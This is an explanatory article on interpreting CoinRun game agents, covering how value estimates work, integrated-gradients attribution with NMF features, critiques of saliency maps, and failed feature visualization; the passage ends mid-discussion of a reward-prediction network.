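# Attribution, feature visualization and editing of value networks in CoinRun-style game agents

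## CoinRun agents, value functions and the question of where value comes from

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps from left to right through a level full of hazards and tries to collect a coin at the far end. The player is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, which means that it acts, receives a numerical reward for certain outcomes, and adjusts itself to collect more reward in future. The network and the character it controls are together called an agent. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov et al., 2018) introduced the game to measure whether an agent can play levels it has never seen.

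Researchers have since also used the game to study the inside of neural networks. At each step, a typical CoinRun network outputs both a choice of action and an estimate of how much reward is still to come. Since 2020, researchers have searched several such networks for internal parts that respond to coins, hazards and goals, and have edited those parts to change what the agent does. Much of this work concerns the reward estimate, and it raises the question of whether an on-screen object that increases the estimate gives the reward itself or only tends to come before it.

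### The rules of the game

The character starts at the far left of the level, and the coin sits at the far right. Between them are stationary buzzsaws, enemies that pace back and forth, and chasms with lava at the bottom, all of which kill the character on contact. There are also harmless boxes, which the character can move past or land on. A level ends when the character dies, when it collects the coin, or after 1,000 time steps. Collecting the coin gives a fixed positive reward (10 points in many versions). This is the only reward in the game, so the agent gets no points for moving through the level and loses none for dying.

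The network's only input is a 64 by 64 pixel colour image centred on the character, so the view scrolls as the character moves. On a long level, the coin is therefore past the right-hand edge of the image much of the time, and the network then has to estimate future reward from other things in the image.

A program generates each level from a number called a seed. It picks a difficulty from 1 to 3, which influences how many sections the level has, how long and high they are, and how often obstacles appear. There are 2<sup>32</sup> seeds, so a network can see new levels throughout training. When Cobbe and colleagues trained agents without a limit on levels, each agent saw about two million. This variety matters because a network can do well on a small set of levels by memorizing them. Their agents trained on only 100 levels completed over 99% of those levels but only about 67% of new ones.

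The generator does not vary everything, though. It shuffles platforms and hazards, but the coin is at the right-hand end every time.

### The Procgen version

A year later, *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) made CoinRun the first member of Procgen, a suite of 16 games with randomly generated levels. The Procgen version looks much like the original but lacks one detail in the corner of the image.

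The original game paints two small squares in the upper left corner of each image, and their shades give the character's horizontal and vertical velocity. They are there because an agent needs to know whether the character is rising or falling to play well, and a single image does not reliably show this. A network can also get this information from several successive frames or from a memory of earlier ones, but in the 2018 experiments agents learned fastest when it was painted into the image.

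The Procgen version drops the squares, and the standard Procgen agent has no memory and receives no earlier frames. Two moments that differ only in the character's speed can therefore look the same to the network, which then has to give them the same estimate. In the original game, an estimate that changes with a few pixels in an otherwise empty corner may be sensible, because those pixels help predict whether the next jump will succeed.

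Researchers have also analysed the internals of networks trained on versions of two other Procgen games, Maze and Heist. In Maze, the player is a mouse looking for a piece of cheese in mazes that range from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 cells. In Heist, the player must steal a gem behind a network of locks. The locks come in three colours, with matching keys scattered around the level, and the keys the player holds appear in the top right corner of the screen. All Procgen games share the same 15 actions, though most need fewer. CoinRun has only 7 distinct actions according to *Instance based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2020), so several of the 15 do nothing.

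### What the value function estimates

The value function of such a network is its estimate of the total discounted reward that the agent will collect from the current state onward. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, write the exact quantity behind the estimate as

$$V^{\pi,\gamma}(s_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{l=0}^{\infty} \gamma^l \, r_{t+l}\right]$$

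Here $s_t$ is the state of the game at time $t$, and $r_{t+l}$ is the reward that arrives $l$ steps later. The policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over all the ways the game might continue under that policy. The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward a little for every step of delay. CoinRun agents usually train with $\gamma = 0.999$. The 2018 paper justifies this value by the length of the levels, which take a very good player between 50 and 500 steps to finish.

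In CoinRun the sum has at most one term that is not zero, because a level contains one coin and nothing else pays. If the coin pays $R$, and the agent has a probability $p$ of reaching it in $k$ steps, the value is simply

$$V = R \cdot p \cdot \gamma^k$$

Suppose the agent has a 95% chance of collecting a coin that is 100 steps away. Since $0.999^{100}$ is about 0.905, the state is worth $0.95 \times 0.905$, or about 0.86 of the coin's reward. With a coin that pays 10, that makes 8.6 points. (The raw output of a real network may be on a different scale, as the standard Procgen settings normalize rewards during training.)

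A value estimate like 0.86 combines how likely the agent is to get the coin with how far away the coin is. A coin that the agent is certain to get in about 150 steps has the same value as a 95% chance of one in 100 steps. The estimate can also rise without anything encouraging coming into view. For an agent that never fails, it would start a 500-step level at about 0.61 of the reward and rise to nearly 1 at the coin, just because the agent gets closer.

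Hazards such as buzzsaws carry no penalty in CoinRun. Death ends the level with a reward of zero, so a hazard lowers the value only by making the agent less likely to collect the coin, or by delaying the coin slightly if the character has to wait for an enemy to pass. If a buzzsaw in the example above kills the character one time in ten, the chance of collecting the coin falls from 95% to 85.5%, and the value falls from 0.86 to about 0.77. Because hazards only reduce the expected reward from the coin, the true value can never be negative, however many buzzsaws are on screen.

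The size of the drop also depends on the agent's policy, because the formula averages over the futures that policy produces. A buzzsaw greatly lowers the value for an agent that often hits it, but should hardly change the value for one that always clears it.

### The actor and the critic

The actor is the part of the network that chooses actions, and the critic is the part that estimates value. In these agents, both use a shared stack of convolutional layers, which scan the picture for local patterns. The network splits only near the end, where it outputs a set of action probabilities and a single number for the value. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes an arrangement of this kind for its Procgen agents.

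The usual training method is proximal policy optimization (PPO), from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. It alternates between playing and updating. Under the standard Procgen settings, 256 copies of the game run side by side for 256 steps each, which yields about 65,000 steps of experience. The algorithm then goes back over these steps and asks of each action whether things turned out better or worse than the critic had predicted. The basic ingredient is the quantity

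$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

This is the reward received, plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value of the previous state. Suppose the critic put the value at 0.80 before a risky jump and at 0.86 after it, in units of the coin's reward. Even though no reward has arrived, $\delta_t$ is about $+0.06$, which counts in favour of the jump. A weighted sum of such terms over the following steps gives the action's advantage. PPO raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one. To limit how far the policy moves, the objective offers no further gain once an action's probability has changed by more than about 20% in the favoured direction.

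The critic learns at the same time, and because the two parts share layers, one objective covers both:

$$L = L^{\text{CLIP}} - c_1 \left(V_\theta(s_t) - V_t^{\text{targ}}\right)^2 + c_2 S$$

The first term is the actor's objective, with its limit on how much the policy can change. The second penalizes the squared difference between the critic's estimate and a target. The last is a bonus for choosing actions somewhat randomly, which keeps the agent exploring. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ set the balance between the terms.

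### Learning from later estimates

PPO usually trains the critic on a target that blends look-aheads of different lengths. Each look-ahead adds up the real rewards for some number of steps, then adds the critic's own estimate of the reward still to come from the state the agent has reached. The target could instead be the reward the agent actually collected by the end of the level, but a batch of 256 steps often stops mid-level, before any coin, and even within a batch the totals vary a lot with luck.

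A parameter $\lambda$ controls the blend. The look-ahead of $k$ steps gets the weight $(1-\lambda)\lambda^{k-1}$, and CoinRun and Procgen agents typically use $\lambda = 0.95$, so short look-aheads dominate. For a state 100 steps before the coin, only the look-aheads long enough to reach the coin include its reward, and their combined weight is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%. The other 99.4% of the weight is on the critic's own estimates for states along the way. At 20 steps before the coin, the look-aheads that include the reward have a combined weight of about 36%.

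The coin's reward reaches the value estimates for the early parts of a level mostly in steps. The critic first learns that states right next to the coin are valuable, then that states leading to those are valuable, and so on over many rounds of training. The update receives the reward only as a number, with no record of which event produced it, so the network can predict it from anything in the picture that helps. In training levels the coin stands right beside the wall that closes off the level, so the wall predicts the reward about as well as the coin does.

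Schulman and colleagues are explicit about what this machinery is for: in methods of this kind the value function helps to estimate how the policy should improve. It is a training aid. Once training is over and the agent plays, the actor outputs its probabilities, the program draws an action from them, and the value estimate plays no part. One could delete the critic's final output and the agent would play exactly as before. (Some other methods do act on values directly. In deep Q-learning, for instance, the network estimates a value for each action and the agent normally takes the highest.)

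The value estimate is relevant to behaviour. The critic shaped the actor during training, and the shared layers still feed both of them, so changing those layers is likely to alter both the estimate and the agent's actions. But a high value for a state does not prove that the agent will try to reach it.

### Three questions about a value estimate

Suppose a network's estimate jumps when a coin scrolls into view. It is tempting to say that the network values the coin. That could mean at least three things, which call for different evidence:

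1. Which things on the screen move the estimate?
2. Would the network still respond to those things if somebody moved or removed them?
3. Which future reward does the estimate stand for?

Researchers can use frames from ordinary play to learn a lot about what changes the network's value estimate. Attribution divides the estimate for a given frame into contributions from different pixels or internal activations. The result describes how the network computed its output on that frame.

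It is harder to tell whether the response survives a change, because ordinary levels keep the coin at the end wall. A network that reacts to the wall and one that reacts to the coin can produce almost the same estimates throughout training. Telling them apart takes levels or edited images that separate the coin from the wall. Langosco and colleagues built such levels and found that agents mostly ignored a coin that was no longer at the end, which is a reason to take seriously the possibility that a value network reacts to the wall.

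A value estimate alone doesn't identify its reward source, the event in the game that gives the reward. In CoinRun only one event gives a reward, so an accurate estimate can only be about that event, but we know this from the rules of the game without examining the network. The 2018 paper also describes a harder variant, CoinRun-Platforms, with many coins per level. Each coin gives a reward of 1, and collecting the full set gives another 9. Ignoring discounting, an estimate of 6 there might stand for six more coins with no chance of the full set, or for a 60% chance of collecting the last coin and the bonus that comes with it.

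In Heist, moving and removing objects can show clearly what the value estimate responds to without showing where the value comes from. A key that the player needs ought to raise the estimate, and deleting it from the level ought to lower the estimate, since the player can no longer open the lock. The network would be responding correctly to the key itself, even though the reward comes from the gem.

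## Which objects raise and lower the value estimate: the 2020 CoinRun study

In the 2020 CoinRun study, researchers trained a strong agent and divided its value estimate for each frame among the objects on the screen. Coins mostly raised the estimate, while buzzsaws and enemies mostly lowered it, as the game's rules would lead one to expect from a network that plays well. On some frames, however, the method gave results that the rules do not predict. For example, a buzzsaw feature raised the estimate at one spot and lowered it at an adjacent spot.

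### The network and its object layer

The agent plays the original CoinRun, with the velocity squares in the corner of the image. Its network receives one image at a time and has no memory. The image goes through five convolutional layers, called 1a, 2a, 2b, 3a and 4a, and then two fully connected layers of 256 and 512 units. The final layer has ten units, one for the value and nine for the actions. Layer 1a has 16 channels and 7 by 7 filters, and the other four convolutional layers each have 32 channels and 5 by 5 filters. A pooling step after every convolutional layer except 2a halves the width and height of the grids.

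Training with PPO lasted about 2 billion time steps. The researchers give the value, which is already discounted for delay, as a percentage of the coin's reward.

The researchers simplified an existing design called IMPALA to make the network easier to study, while trying to keep its performance. Cutting the number of convolutional layers from 12 to 5 seemed to matter most. The features that recognize objects were concentrated in layer 2b of the smaller network, whereas in the deeper one they were spread over several layers, among other features that were harder to name. The same analysis of a standard Procgen agent might therefore give much less clear results.

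Given the filter sizes, each activation in layer 2b depends on a patch of the image 24 pixels wide. This is large enough to contain an object and some of its surroundings, which helps explain why the layer is a good place to look for objects. By layer 4a, the patch is wider than the image. The researchers found that the layers before 2b mostly detect memorized arrangements of colour, while the layers after it respond to combinations of objects that are hard to decipher.

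Layer 2b has 32 channels, each a grid of about 32 by 32 positions, so a single frame produces roughly 33,000 activations. Attribution assigns each activation a share of the value estimate.

### Integrated gradients on a hidden layer

To do this, the researchers split the network in two at layer 2b. Let $A$ be the part that turns an image $x$ into activations, and let $F$ be the rest, up to the value output. Then

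$$V(x) = F(A(x))$$

A simple way to measure an activation's contribution is to multiply it by the gradient of $F$, the rate at which the value changes with that activation. This goes wrong when the response levels off. Suppose there is only one activation $a$, and $F(a) = \min(a, 1)$, which rises with $a$ up to 1 and is flat after that. At $a = 2$, the gradient is 0, so the computed contribution is $2 \times 0 = 0$, even though the output is 1 and would be 0 without the activation.

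*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses this function to motivate integrated gradients, a method that adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline to the actual input. In the example, the gradient is 1 while $a$ goes from 0 to 1, and 0 while it goes from 1 to 2, so the total is 1, the full change in the output.

Sundararajan and colleagues attribute outputs to a network's inputs, such as pixels. The CoinRun researchers instead attribute the value to the activations of layer 2b, along the straight line from zero to $A(x)$. The contribution of activation $i$ is

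$$c_i = A_i(x) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i}\big(\alpha A(x)\big)\, d\alpha$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, all the activations grow together from nothing to their actual strength. To see what the contributions add up to, treat $F(\alpha A(x))$ as a function of $\alpha$ alone. By the chain rule, its slope is the sum of every $A_i(x)$ times the matching gradient, which is exactly what stands inside the integrals. So

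$$\sum_i c_i = \int_0^1 \frac{d}{d\alpha} F\big(\alpha A(x)\big)\, d\alpha = F(A(x)) - F(0) = V(x) - F(0)$$

This property, called completeness, means that the contributions add up to the difference between the network's value estimate on this frame and the estimate it would give if layer 2b's activations were all zero.

In practice, a computer approximates the integral with an average over a few points. The CoinRun researchers used ten, at $\alpha = 0.1, 0.2, \ldots, 1$. In the toy example, four of those points fall on the slope, one on the bend and five on the flat part, so the result is either 0.8 or 1.0, depending on which gradient the software assigns at the bend. Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the true difference, so ten is fewer than they suggest. The error in a real network could be smaller or larger than in the toy example.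 They recommend checking the sum each time, which takes little computation and would reveal the error.

### What the baseline leaves out

Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline at which the output is close to zero, so that the contributions account for the whole output. A black image works for an image classifier. But the researchers report that $F(0)$ in the CoinRun network is far from zero, on the same order as the average value estimate.

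This limits what the contributions can explain. Suppose $F(0)$ is 90% and the estimate on some frame is 95%. The contributions of everything on the screen add up to 5 points, and the other 90 aren't attributed to any object. An agent that nearly always gets the coin has a high value estimate most of the time, and the attribution explains only the changes around that level. So the researchers describe positive contributions as "good news" and negative ones as "bad news".

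The attribution can also miss the effect of an object's absence. Activations in this layer are never negative, and an activation of zero always gets a contribution of zero because the formula multiplies by $A_i(x)$. If no coin is in view and the coin channel's activation is zero, the attribution shows nothing for the coin, even though a coin would have raised the estimate.

The split between activations also depends on the path, although the total does not. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$. Integrated gradients assigns the entire output to $x_1$, which sets the minimum. Another method, which averages over the orders in which the variables could be switched on, assigns half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective". The choice would be just as subjective for a value estimate that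 rises only when two features are present together.

The method can also be applied to a hidden layer in different ways. One established way is to treat the hidden activations as the input to the rest of the network, as *Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Riemann-Stieltjes Integrated Gradient-based Localization* (2022) also describes for image classifiers. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) instead describes conductance, which measures how much of the change in the output flows through each hidden neuron along a path of images from a blank one to the real one. Because the two methods follow different paths, they can divide the same total differently among the neurons.

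### Reducing the contributions to a few features

Nobody can read 33,000 contributions per frame. To summarize them, the researchers used non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), which approximates a large table of non-negative numbers as a product of two smaller ones:

$$M \approx W H, \qquad W \geq 0,\; H \geq 0$$

They sampled a few thousand frames from the agent's play, far enough apart to avoid near-duplicates, and computed the contributions for each. The table $M$ has a row for every position in every frame and a column for each of the 32 channels. Each row of $H$ is a feature, defined by how much of each channel it includes. The entries of $W$ measure how strongly each feature is present at each position. The method doesn't use a row's location in the image, so a buzzsaw on the left and one on the right can count towards the same feature.

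NMF is more commonly applied to activations. The researchers tried that too, but when using only a few features, they got more relevant ones from attributions. Factorizing activations may give a feature to a channel that responds strongly to, for example, the end of a platform, even if the channel has little effect on the value. Attributions take that effect into account, so factorizing them favors channels whose responses matter to the output.

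Attributions can be negative, however, and NMF cannot handle negative numbers. The researchers therefore split each row of the table into two, one for the positive contributions and one for the sizes of the negative ones. For example, a row with contributions of $+3$ from one channel and $-2$ from another becomes $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$. They restored the signs when displaying the results. Each feature therefore represents a channel, or a mix of channels, regardless of the direction of its effect, so the buzzsaw feature can raise the value estimate in one place and lower it in another.

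Most of the resulting features were close to a single channel, so in this network NMF mainly picked out the channels that matter most. The researchers then named each feature by looking at pieces of game images that activate it strongly.

### Coins, buzzsaws and enemies

The researchers illustrate the method on one hand-picked frame, using four features they labelled buzzsaw, coin, enemy moving left, and agent or enemy moving right. Each feature could contribute to the value at about 1,000 positions, which gives some 4,000 possible contributions. The ten largest account for more than 80% of the total, counting both positive and negative contributions.

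The contributions are concentrated in such small dots that the researchers spread them over neighbouring positions for display, to make them easier to see and compare. The researchers suggest that the network recognizes objects by small, specific arrangements of pixels. A CoinRun buzzsaw looks nearly the same every time, so a few pixels may be enough to identify it, whereas an image classifier trained on photographs has to recognize dogs in every pose and light.

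Over whole stretches of play, as expected, coins usually raised the value estimate, and enemies and buzzsaws usually lowered it. For hazards this agrees with the true value function, because a buzzsaw lowers the true value by making the agent less likely to reach the coin.

The researchers also used this display to investigate the agent's failures, which occur in about one level out of every 200. They published three cases, again picked by hand:

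- The agent was in mid-air when a moving enemy passed in front of a buzzsaw and hid it. The agent drifted too far to the right, and by the time the buzzsaw reappeared it was too late to avoid it.
- The agent pressed "down" to delay a jump. It was standing on a box at the time, where "down" also means stepping off, and it landed on an enemy.
- The agent was jumping towards a platform that slipped below the bottom edge of the image. It stopped short of where the platform was.

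The network's lack of memory easily explains the cases with the hidden buzzsaw and the vanished platform, since an object that leaves the picture can no longer affect the network's outputs. Bad luck in the random draw of actions often contributed too. These explanations are plausible, but a careful viewer could have reached much the same ones from the video alone. Attribution adds more when the picture looks harmless and the estimate changes anyway.

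### A false coin and a false buzzsaw

The researchers found such cases by searching for time steps with an unusually high or low advantage, which is PPO's measure of how much better or worse the agent did than the critic had predicted. In one case, the value estimate rose from 95% to 98% for a single step because the coin feature responded to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background that happened to be next to a wall.

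The arithmetic shows why the search works. If the estimate went back to 95% on the next step and no reward arrived, then

$$\delta = 0 + 0.999 \times 0.95 - 0.98 \approx -0.031$$

The agent's value estimate normally rises by a fraction of a point per step, so a sudden loss of 3 points stands out. A sudden rise of that size could mean that the coin is about 31 steps closer or that the agent is 3% more likely to reach it. A coin in view would suggest both.

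In the other case, the estimate fell from 94% to 85%, again for one step, which corresponds to an additional risk of death of about one in ten. The buzzsaw feature responded to the character, which was blue-grey and crouching against a mottled background. A real buzzsaw was also present, but most of the effect was attributed to the character.

Neither error lasted long enough to affect the agent's behaviour. Both are better evidence than the failure stories, because consecutive frames are nearly identical. The estimate jumped when something small in the picture changed, and attribution linked the jump to a specific feature in a specific place. One could test this by painting over the yellow-brown shape and running the network on the frame again. If the estimate dropped back to 95%, that would be strong evidence that the shape caused the jump.

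### Contributions with an unexpected sign

In the frame with the four features, the buzzsaw feature contributes positively at one position and negatively right beside it. The researchers' best guess is that this comes from collinearity, meaning that several signals in the training data nearly always occur together.

They illustrate this with the coin and the long wall at the end of every level. Suppose the estimate ought to rise by 2 points when the end of the level comes into view. The network can add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or it can add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Training on ordinary levels gives no reason to prefer either version, since their estimates differ only when the coin and the wall come apart:

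| In view | Coin +1, wall +1 | Coin +3, wall −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Coin and wall | +2 | +2 |
| Coin only | +1 | +3 |
| Wall only | +1 | −1 |

If this explanation is right, the attribution correctly describes a network that subtracts a point for the wall. It would still be wrong to conclude that walls predict less reward, since in the training levels a long wall appears exactly when the coin is close. The same reasoning could explain the two neighbouring positions. A buzzsaw spans several positions that always activate together, so contributions of $+1$ and $-4$ at two of them have the same effect as $-3$ at one.

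A more extreme version of the problem occurs with what statisticians call a suppressor variable, which is unrelated to what a model predicts but helps the model remove noise from another signal. If the coin channel also responded to yellow backgrounds, and a second channel responded only to yellow backgrounds, the network could subtract the second from the first. On a yellow background without a coin, the attribution would then show $+1$ for the coin channel and $-1$ for the background channel, although neither attribution reflects anything about future reward.

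*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) lists integrated gradients among the methods that give suppressor variables non-zero importance. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) derives this effect mathematically for several methods when features are correlated, and finds that keeping only the highest-ranked features generally does not remove it. CoinRun levels have many correlated features, so the network may contain suppressors, though nobody has shown that it does. Attribution alone could not distinguish a suppressor from a feature that actually predicts lower reward.

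The method also gives odd results on frames where the network's output is extreme. When the network mistook the character for a buzzsaw, most features had both large positive and large negative contributions. The researchers aren't sure why, but they suspect the features interacted in more complicated ways than usual. A good part of the attribution also fell outside all the NMF features, and the researchers display this leftover as a separate "residual". The residual may be a side effect of how they chose the features. The factorization gives every sampled frame equal weight, so a rare frame has almost no effect on which features NMF finds, even if it shows a network error, which is often what most needs explaining.

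### What a contribution does not predict

A positive contribution does not imply that more of the feature would raise the estimate, as Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. For example, the function $F(a) = 1 - |a - 1|$ rises until $a = 1$ and then falls. At $a = 1.5$ the output is 0.5, and integrated gradients correctly gives $a$ a contribution of $+0.5$ relative to a baseline of $a = 0$. But increasing $a$ to 2 would lower the output to 0.

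Their theorems cover every attribution method that is complete and linear, including integrated gradients. Linear roughly means that features that do not interact get the same contributions as they would on their own. For a reasonably flexible class of models, someone who knows only the attribution cannot be sure of doing better than a coin toss when guessing how the output responds to a change in a feature. Changing a feature may change the output even if its contribution is zero.

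This worst-case result shows that misleading networks exist for every attribution one might see, but not how often training produces them. Bilodeau and colleagues also found that the methods could fail in experiments on eight standard datasets. They advise deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the model repeatedly on changed inputs. For CoinRun, that would mean deleting the buzzsaw from the frame and recording the new estimate.

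An object's contribution to the value estimate also differs from its contribution to the agent's success. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) makes this point about Shapley values, which divide an output among features by averaging each feature's effect over all the orders in which the features could be added. Applied to a value function, Shapley values explain its predictions but not how the features affect the agent's behaviour. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) treats behaviour, outcomes and predictions as separate things to explain.

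The buzzsaw feature usually lowers the value estimate, but the agent does much better with the feature than without it, because it helps the agent jump in time. When the researchers later edited the weights to remove the feature, the agent ran into buzzsaws far more often.

### Do the objections to saliency maps apply?

The CoinRun display is a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that matter most to a network's output. Most work on explaining game agents is about their behaviour. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, sorts more than 250 papers by whether they explain a whole policy, a stretch of play or a single action, and has no separate category for the value estimate. The best-known criticism of saliency maps also comes from work on behaviour.

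Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims about game agents that rested on saliency maps and found that only three came with further experimental evidence. They then tested three typical claims on two Atari games, using versions that let them move objects freely.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Saliency maps light up around a "tunnel" through the bricks, which people have taken as evidence that the agent aims for tunnels. Atrey and colleagues tested this by shifting the bricks and the tunnel sideways. If the agent had learned about tunnels in general, the bright spot should have moved with the tunnel at about the same strength. Instead, the bright spot faded when the bricks moved left and grew when they moved right.

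Their other tests used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, in which the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. They froze the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. The agent played worse in every case, to very different degrees, but the saliency of the score hardly changed. They also tested the impression that enemies become more salient as they get closer, by moving enemies towards or away from the player. The correlation between distance and saliency was close to zero (between −0.06 and 0.04). They concluded that saliency maps are useful for coming up with hypotheses but poor at confirming them.

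Many saliency methods blur or mask part of the image. This produces pictures that the game would never draw, and the network's response to them may mean little. The CoinRun study partly avoids this problem by applying integrated gradients to layer 2b, which leaves the image unchanged. However, the integration path passes through scaled-down activations that perhaps no real image would produce.

The Amidar score result also has no direct equivalent. A saliency map can stay the same while an agent's play gets much worse, because its brightness doesn't have to match any particular quantity. With integrated gradients, the contributions must add up to the value estimate minus a constant, so if the estimate falls by 9 points, their sum does too, apart from numerical error. But the agent's play could still get worse without any change in the value attribution, because the actions come from different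 outputs.

Naming objects is another advantage, though a limited one. The viewer of a pixel map has to decide whether a bright patch marks the ball, the tunnel or the empty space behind it. A feature in layer 2b has a label, so the claim is more definite. But the label only summarizes what usually activates the feature, as the example of the crouching character showed.

The tunnel result applies in full, because the 2020 attributions come from ordinary levels and cannot show whether the coin feature would have the same effect away from the end wall. The criticism of after-the-fact explanations also applies, especially to the three hand-picked failures. But removing the buzzsaw feature was a direct experimental test, which gives the study much stronger evidence than most of the claims in the survey have.

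### Saliency with experiments attached

More recent work suggests that saliency maps can work better when researchers average them over many frames and then run experiments. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) added up the saliency of each object's pixels to profile how much each object mattered to each agent. They profiled ten agents for each of four training methods.

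In Breakout, agents trained with deep Q-learning and a close relative of it had about 60% of their saliency on the bricks, compared with about 20% for agents trained with PPO and another actor-critic method. As these profiles predicted, when the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, the Q-learning agents failed almost completely, while the actor-critic agents played as before. Changing the colour of the score and the wall, which had little saliency for any of the agents, made no measurable difference.

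Beylier and colleagues also built versions of Pong with two balls, including one in which the second ball gave no reward. Agents trained on that version still showed some saliency on the second ball, and they sometimes went after it when given a choice. So an object can affect a network's output, and even attract the agent, without being a source of reward.

The main results held up when they repeated the analysis with three other saliency methods. Their approach has weaknesses, some of which the CoinRun method avoids. Someone has to define the objects in advance, whereas NMF found the CoinRun features without labels and people named them afterwards. For the Atari games and Pong, their main method also keeps only positive contributions, so it cannot show whether an object is good or bad for the agent. Because they measure saliency through a layer shared by the actor and critic, a profile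 shows what the agent relies on in general but reveals little about the value estimate in particular.

Agreement between several methods is reassuring but not conclusive, because they could all be wrong in the same way. In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) argue that the field still lacks complex systems whose inner workings are fully known and can be used to check explanations. They built one by rewriting the Atari 2600 console as differentiable software, which reproduces all 64 supported games exactly. So far they have tried gradient methods on the path from the joystick to the screen. Only the console's mechanism is known, so a trained network that plays on it remains as opaque as before.

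In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested whether ordinary people could work out an agent's goal from explanations of its decisions. They trained four Ms. Pacman agents with different rewards, one each for eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, staying alive, and dying quickly. They then showed explanations to 100 participants and asked which goal each agent had. With saliency maps, participants were right 22.5% of the time, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, and the most common answer for each of the four goals was wrong. With videos of the agent in similar situations during training, participants were right 53% of the time.

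These maps highlighted what influenced the agent's next action, so the result does not directly apply to maps of the value estimate. Another explanation in the same survey listed the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps. Participants using it were right 34.9% of the time overall, but 50.5% of the time for the agent rewarded for dying, probably because only that agent's list included negative numbers. A map of value contributions also shows which are positive and which are negative, and might have helped some participants, but Towers and colleagues did not include one.

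## Visualizing what the network's features detect

Labels such as "coin" and "buzzsaw" are human interpretations of channels in layer 2b, each of which outputs only a grid of numbers. To find out what in the game makes those numbers large, researchers usually use feature visualization, which produces or selects images that strongly activate a feature. The CoinRun researchers first tried to generate such images from scratch, as people do for image classifiers, but this failed on their network. Naming the features by looking at frames from actual play worked much better, though it can make a label look more certain than it is.

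### Drawing images by gradient ascent

To draw an image for one neuron (a single position in one channel's grid), the computer starts from random noise. It works out how the neuron's activation would change with each pixel, shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the activation, and repeats this many times. Each step is

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta \, \nabla_x a(x_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $a(x)$ is the neuron's activation, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The network's weights stay fixed throughout.

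The researchers applied this method to their network and, for comparison, to GoogLeNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. In the first layer, which computes simple filters of the input, the two networks gave comparable pictures. In an intermediate layer, the method still worked well for GoogLeNet, but layer 2b of the CoinRun network gave only featureless clouds of colour.

Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2018) had earlier tried feature visualization on Atari agents in *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, with mixed results. For the submarine game Seaquest, they used an agent trained with Rainbow, a refined form of deep Q-learning. The image for one of its output neurons seemed to contain the submarine's position and the seabed. The method produced nothing recognizable for an ordinary deep Q-learning agent.

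The CoinRun researchers tried to rescue the method in several ways:

- They varied the jitter, a random shift of the image between steps that favours patterns which still work after a small move. (Rotating and rescaling the image often helps with classifiers too, but makes less sense for a game whose pictures never rotate or change size.)
- The drawings tended towards pure colours such as black, red and cyan, so they added a penalty on the first layer's activations. The area of pure colour shrank, but the pictures got no clearer.
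- They replaced the single neuron with other targets. One was a "caricature", which matches and exaggerates the activations that a real frame produces. Others were the weighted combinations of channels that NMF finds.
- They retrained the network on a version of the game with randomly generated sprites, the small drawings that represent characters and objects.
- They added noise to the training images, and briefly tried adversarial training, which uses images altered to mislead the network.

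None of this noticeably improved the pictures.

### Why the drawings fail

The researchers' explanation is that CoinRun requires very little visual ability, so the network can recognize each object from a few pixels. These shortcuts work on the narrow range of images the game produces, but gradient ascent searches among all possible images, where the shortcuts respond unpredictably.

An example with invented weights shows how this can happen. A neuron in layer 2b depends on a patch 24 pixels wide, which contains $24 \times 24 \times 3 = 1{,}728$ colour values. Suppose the neuron is roughly linear and responds to coins through 10 pixels, or 30 values, with weights of 0.05 each. Drawing those pixels at full strength adds $30 \times 0.05 = 1.5$ to the activation. If the remaining values have weights of about 0.01, shifting each by only 0.1 in the direction that raises the activation adds about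 1.7, so a faint tint over the whole patch activates the neuron more than a coin does.

The same simplification would explain the pure colours. A linear neuron's activation is highest when every red, green and blue value is at its maximum or minimum, which leaves only eight possible colours. But a real network isn't linear, and the researchers list the cause of the colour clouds among their open questions.

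*Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* (Filan, 2024) provides more direct evidence that networks trained on CoinRun images can respond wildly to other images. Its networks predicted the immediate reward from two successive frames and were not agents. The reward was 10 for reaching the coin and 0 otherwise. The main network predicted it well on ordinary play, with a mean squared error of 0.046, compared with 0.92 for always guessing the average reward.

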